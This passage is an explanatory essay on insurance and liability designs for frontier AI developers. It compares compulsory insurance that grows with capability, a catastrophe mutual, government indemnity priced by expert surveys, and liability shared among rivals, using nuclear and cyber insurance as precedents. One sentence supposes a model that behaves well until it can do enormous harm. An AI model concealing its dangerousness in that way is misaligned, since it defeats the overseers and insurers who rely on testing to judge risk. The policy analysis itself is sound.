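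The accident record still supports Trout's main point. By the time of Three Mile Island, American commercial reactors had run for roughly 500 years in total, and at the government's rate the chance of a core melting by then was only about 2.5%. Trout also cites a 1992 study of past accidents that found the insurers' figure more accurate.

But that figure was much too high for the years that followed. At 1 in 400, a fleet of about 100 reactors would have had ten more accidents of this kind over the next four decades, and it had none. The insurers may have been right about the reactors of the 1970s, which then became much safer.

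Trout says that critical safety incidents at nuclear plants have fallen by more than a factor of ten, "in no small part thanks to insurers." Weil credits strict regulation, though he thinks the rules have almost entirely stifled the industry since Congress strengthened them in 1974. Utilities also had their own reasons to avoid damage to their plants, and *Coping with nuclear power risks*, from the electric utilities' research institute, argued that doing so generally served public safety too.

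Since all of this happened at once, nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to insurers. Insurers had less power than the federal regulator, which could order a plant to close. Trout himself describes the insurers' inspections and ratings as a supplement to public efforts. AI insurers would have no comparable regulator alongside them.

### Why Weil would not copy the cap

Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested Price-Anderson as a possible model for AI, but Weil objects to its limit on liability. If a similar law capped liability at $13.5 billion, the developer in the example would expect to pay $13.5 million a year instead of $500 million, which would reduce its incentive to prevent the catastrophe by 97%.

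Weil thinks such a cap makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims. Regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, so safety there doesn't depend on the threat of damages. He doesn't think rules can do the same for very capable AI systems, so he wants developers and their insurers to bear as much of the risk as they can. A 2002 Cato Institute article had already applied the principle that polluters should pay to Price-Anderson itself.

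Trout is less worried about a cap if it is high, because he expects developers and insurers to do little more for safety once the possible damages pass a certain level. A cap of $500 billion would change nothing for the developer in the example, which couldn't pay more anyway. But insurers would want a much lower cap, and a low cap would excuse the developer from damages it could have paid.

### Four ways to go beyond a developer's assets

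Weil proposes requiring developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous. Trout would require them to hold a large policy for specific catastrophes, preferably from a mutual insurer. He has also proposed that the government sell cover for losses too large for any private insurer. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Ben Gil Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes making developers pay for harm that a rival caused but could not pay for. He calls this shared residual liability.

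The table applies each proposal to the $1 billion precaution. It assumes that there are five developers worth $500 billion each, that everyone knows the true risk, and that insurers charge only what they expect to pay out. The figures exclude the cost of the precaution itself.

| Arrangement | Developer's expected yearly cost | Saving from halving the risk | Does it take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
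| Liability alone | $500 million | $250 million | No |
| $20 billion of compulsory insurance on top of its assets | $520 million | $260 million | Only if the insurer insists |
| $2 billion policy from a mutual | About $500 million | About $250 million | Only if the mutual insists |
| Government cover for a fee equal to the expected harm | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | Yes |
| Liability shared by all five developers | $500 million for its own risk | $250 million, plus $1 billion for its rivals | Only if its rivals help pay |

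### Insurance that grows with the danger

Under Weil's plan, insurers would set premiums based on the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests and how widely the developer's models were used. Each policy would cover the whole company for a year. A big change, such as a new frontier training run or a decision to let anyone download a model, would trigger a new assessment. He compares this to workers' compensation, where insurers base the premium on estimated payroll and correct it at the end of the year.

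Unlike a premium based on revenue, this would account for models a company was training but not yet selling. A developer whose systems were hard to evaluate would also pay more, which would give it a reason to allow outside testing.

According to Trout, Weil would prefer a policy that pays only after the developer has used up its own assets. This avoids moral hazard because the developer itself pays for any accident its assets can cover. But a $20 billion policy would add only 4% to what this developer's victims could collect. The insurer would also lose nothing in an accident costing less than $500 billion, so it would have little reason to worry about ordinary accidents.

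For catastrophes too large for any insurer to cover, Weil suggests shared liability among developers, a government backstop and the punitive damages he proposes for near misses. He also expects the precautions that prevent insurable losses to make catastrophes less likely. The July break-in is a good example, since better containment would help prevent both the hacking of a company and something much worse. It is less clear that such precautions would work against a model that behaved well until it could do enormous harm.

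Another weakness of his 2024 version was that it accepted investors' money in place of insurance. The richest developers could easily use that option, and then no insurer would examine their models.

### A mutual for catastrophes

Trout would close that loophole by refusing to count pure captives or a developer's own savings. He points out that Microsoft and Google's parent company already have captives, and he doesn't expect a subsidiary to restrain the company that owns it. If captives counted, the largest developers could also insure themselves while smaller ones had to find insurance elsewhere.

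Trout's mandate would apply only to the few frontier developers and only to specific catastrophes. Each developer would need at least $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a strong credit rating. The policy couldn't exclude the losses that insurers usually avoid, such as the failure of critical infrastructure or harm from biological weapons. He thinks a mandate for $100 million of general AI cover would instead produce many small policies and little effort to prevent disasters.

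At the 6% to 10% rate he estimated for smaller catastrophe policies, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. But he doubts that insurers would willingly sell much more than $500 million. He therefore prefers a mutual insurer, which could borrow engineers from the developers and would return any surplus to those companies. His fallback, a joint company like American Nuclear Insurers, would probably charge more.

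A $2 billion policy would cover 0.04% of a $5 trillion catastrophe, so it would barely reduce the damage that the developer could not pay for. The policy would mainly be useful for giving someone outside the developer a reason to inspect the developer and the power to refuse cover. Pooling would also be weak, because with five members and no reinsurance, a single $2 billion claim would cost each member $400 million.

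Trout argues that no single developer would control the mutual's board. That would protect against one reckless member, but not against five who are all too optimistic or all want looser rules so they can release models sooner. Insurers in the US are exempt from much of federal antitrust law but not from its ban on boycotts, so the mutual couldn't exclude a developer arbitrarily. If it refused to cover a rival's new model, it would need to show that it was acting out of concern for safety.

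Weil and Trout also disagree about what should happen if nobody will insure a developer. Weil thinks that a developer that can't afford insurance should slow down or change direction. Trout says that halting AI development because insurance is unavailable would be a "pyrrhic victory," so he wants the government to make sure somebody sells it. That seems to weaken the threat of refusal, because a developer has less to fear from one insurer's refusal if it expects the government to find it another.

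### A fee based on expert surveys

Governments tend to pay for disasters that nobody else can afford, so developers already have a kind of free insurance. In Trout's scheme, the government would charge for this insurance. Every frontier developer would have to pay a fee equal to the harm it was expected to cause, and the government would promise to cover the losses, which is called indemnity. The fee could make developers take account even of the risk of human extinction, which would leave nobody to compensate.

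The government would set the fee by surveying experts, including people who work for the developers. To encourage honest answers, it would use a method called Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an answer and predicts what the others will say, and experts earn a bonus if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. For example, if 30% of the experts say that a developer's yearly risk is at least 0.1%, but the group predicted on average that only 15% would, those 30% get the bonus. People usually expect their own opinion to be more common than others expect it to be, so in theory each expert does best by answering honestly.

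The method rewards honesty, but honest experts can still be wrong, and there may be no way to find out until a catastrophe happens. Developers would also gain from a low estimate. Cutting it from 0.1% to 0.01% would save the developer in the example $4.5 billion a year, far more than any plausible survey bonus. If many of the experts worked for five companies that all wanted lower fees, those companies could agree on what to say.

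The fee also has to depend on how careful each developer is. Trout criticizes the federal oil spill fund because it collects the same tax on every barrel, so a careful company pays as much as a careless one of the same size. An AI fee based only on computing power would have the same fault.

The government would spend some of the money on safety research, matching what developers contributed under a formula that favors projects with broad support. A project's total funding would be the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions:

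*F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²*

Under this formula, five developers could fund the $30 million discovery from the earlier example by contributing $1.2 million each, with the government adding $24 million. If one developer dropped out, the total would fall to $19.2 million. Each developer would have good reason to contribute, because spending $1.2 million could save it $10 million.

Trout and colleagues note that Price-Anderson has made the government a modest profit. But claims from an American reactor accident have never reached the government's layer of coverage, so the profit doesn't show that the government charged enough for the risk.

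### Making rivals pay

Friedman models his proposal on state guaranty associations, which make other insurers help pay claims when one insurer fails. If a developer caused more harm than it could pay for, the other frontier developers would cover the rest. Riskier companies would pay larger shares, perhaps under a formula based on computing power and AI revenue. He compares this to how the federal deposit insurer charges banks. Price-Anderson's second layer works similarly but limits what each reactor's owner can owe.

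He hopes developers would start to monitor each other, since they understand the technology better than regulators or insurers do. They might form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have, or share methods for making models safer.

In the table's example, the $1 billion precaution would save the careless developer and each of its four rivals $250 million a year. Together they would save $1.25 billion, so the precaution would be worth paying for jointly. But if one rival refused to contribute, the other four companies would only break even, and each company would prefer to let the others pay. They would also have to show competitors how their models work, and an agreement to slow down might break antitrust law, so Weil suggests that exemptions may be needed.

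Shared liability would also fail to reward careful developers in the largest disasters. Together, the five developers are worth $2.5 trillion, so a $5 trillion catastrophe would bankrupt all of them, even a careful one that owed a smaller share. The smaller share would help in a $1 trillion catastrophe, where the four rivals would have to divide a bill of $500 billion.

### Which failures of cyber insurance would remain

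Cyber insurers often sold policies too small to pay for inspections, based prices on unreliable answers, and excluded some of the largest losses. The four proposals would fix different parts of this.

| Proposal | What it would avoid | What it would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance that grows with capability | Policies too small to pay for proper inspections | Competing insurers that ask too little for fear of losing a customer |
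| Mutual or joint insurer | Competitors that undercut an insurer after it pays for prevention, and exclusions for the named catastrophes | Too few accidents to show which precautions work |
| Government indemnity | Lack of private capital for correlated losses, and savings from defeating lawsuits | Prices based on guesses |
| Shared liability | Exclusions for the largest losses, up to what developers own | Prices based on a company's size instead of its care |

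A mutual might collect more of the missing data than the others, because its members could tell it about near misses they would never report to an ordinary insurer.

Secrecy would be a problem under all four proposals. Lawyers handling data breaches discouraged written reports because victims could use them in court, and they would have the same reason under any proposal that relied on lawsuits. Shared liability could make this worse. A developer that found a serious fault in a rival's model would normally have a commercial reason to expose it, but not if the resulting lawsuits might cost it billions too.

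The government's fee wouldn't depend on lawsuits, but a developer could still lower it by hiding a worrying test result from the experts. The government would therefore need the power to see results the developer hadn't volunteered.
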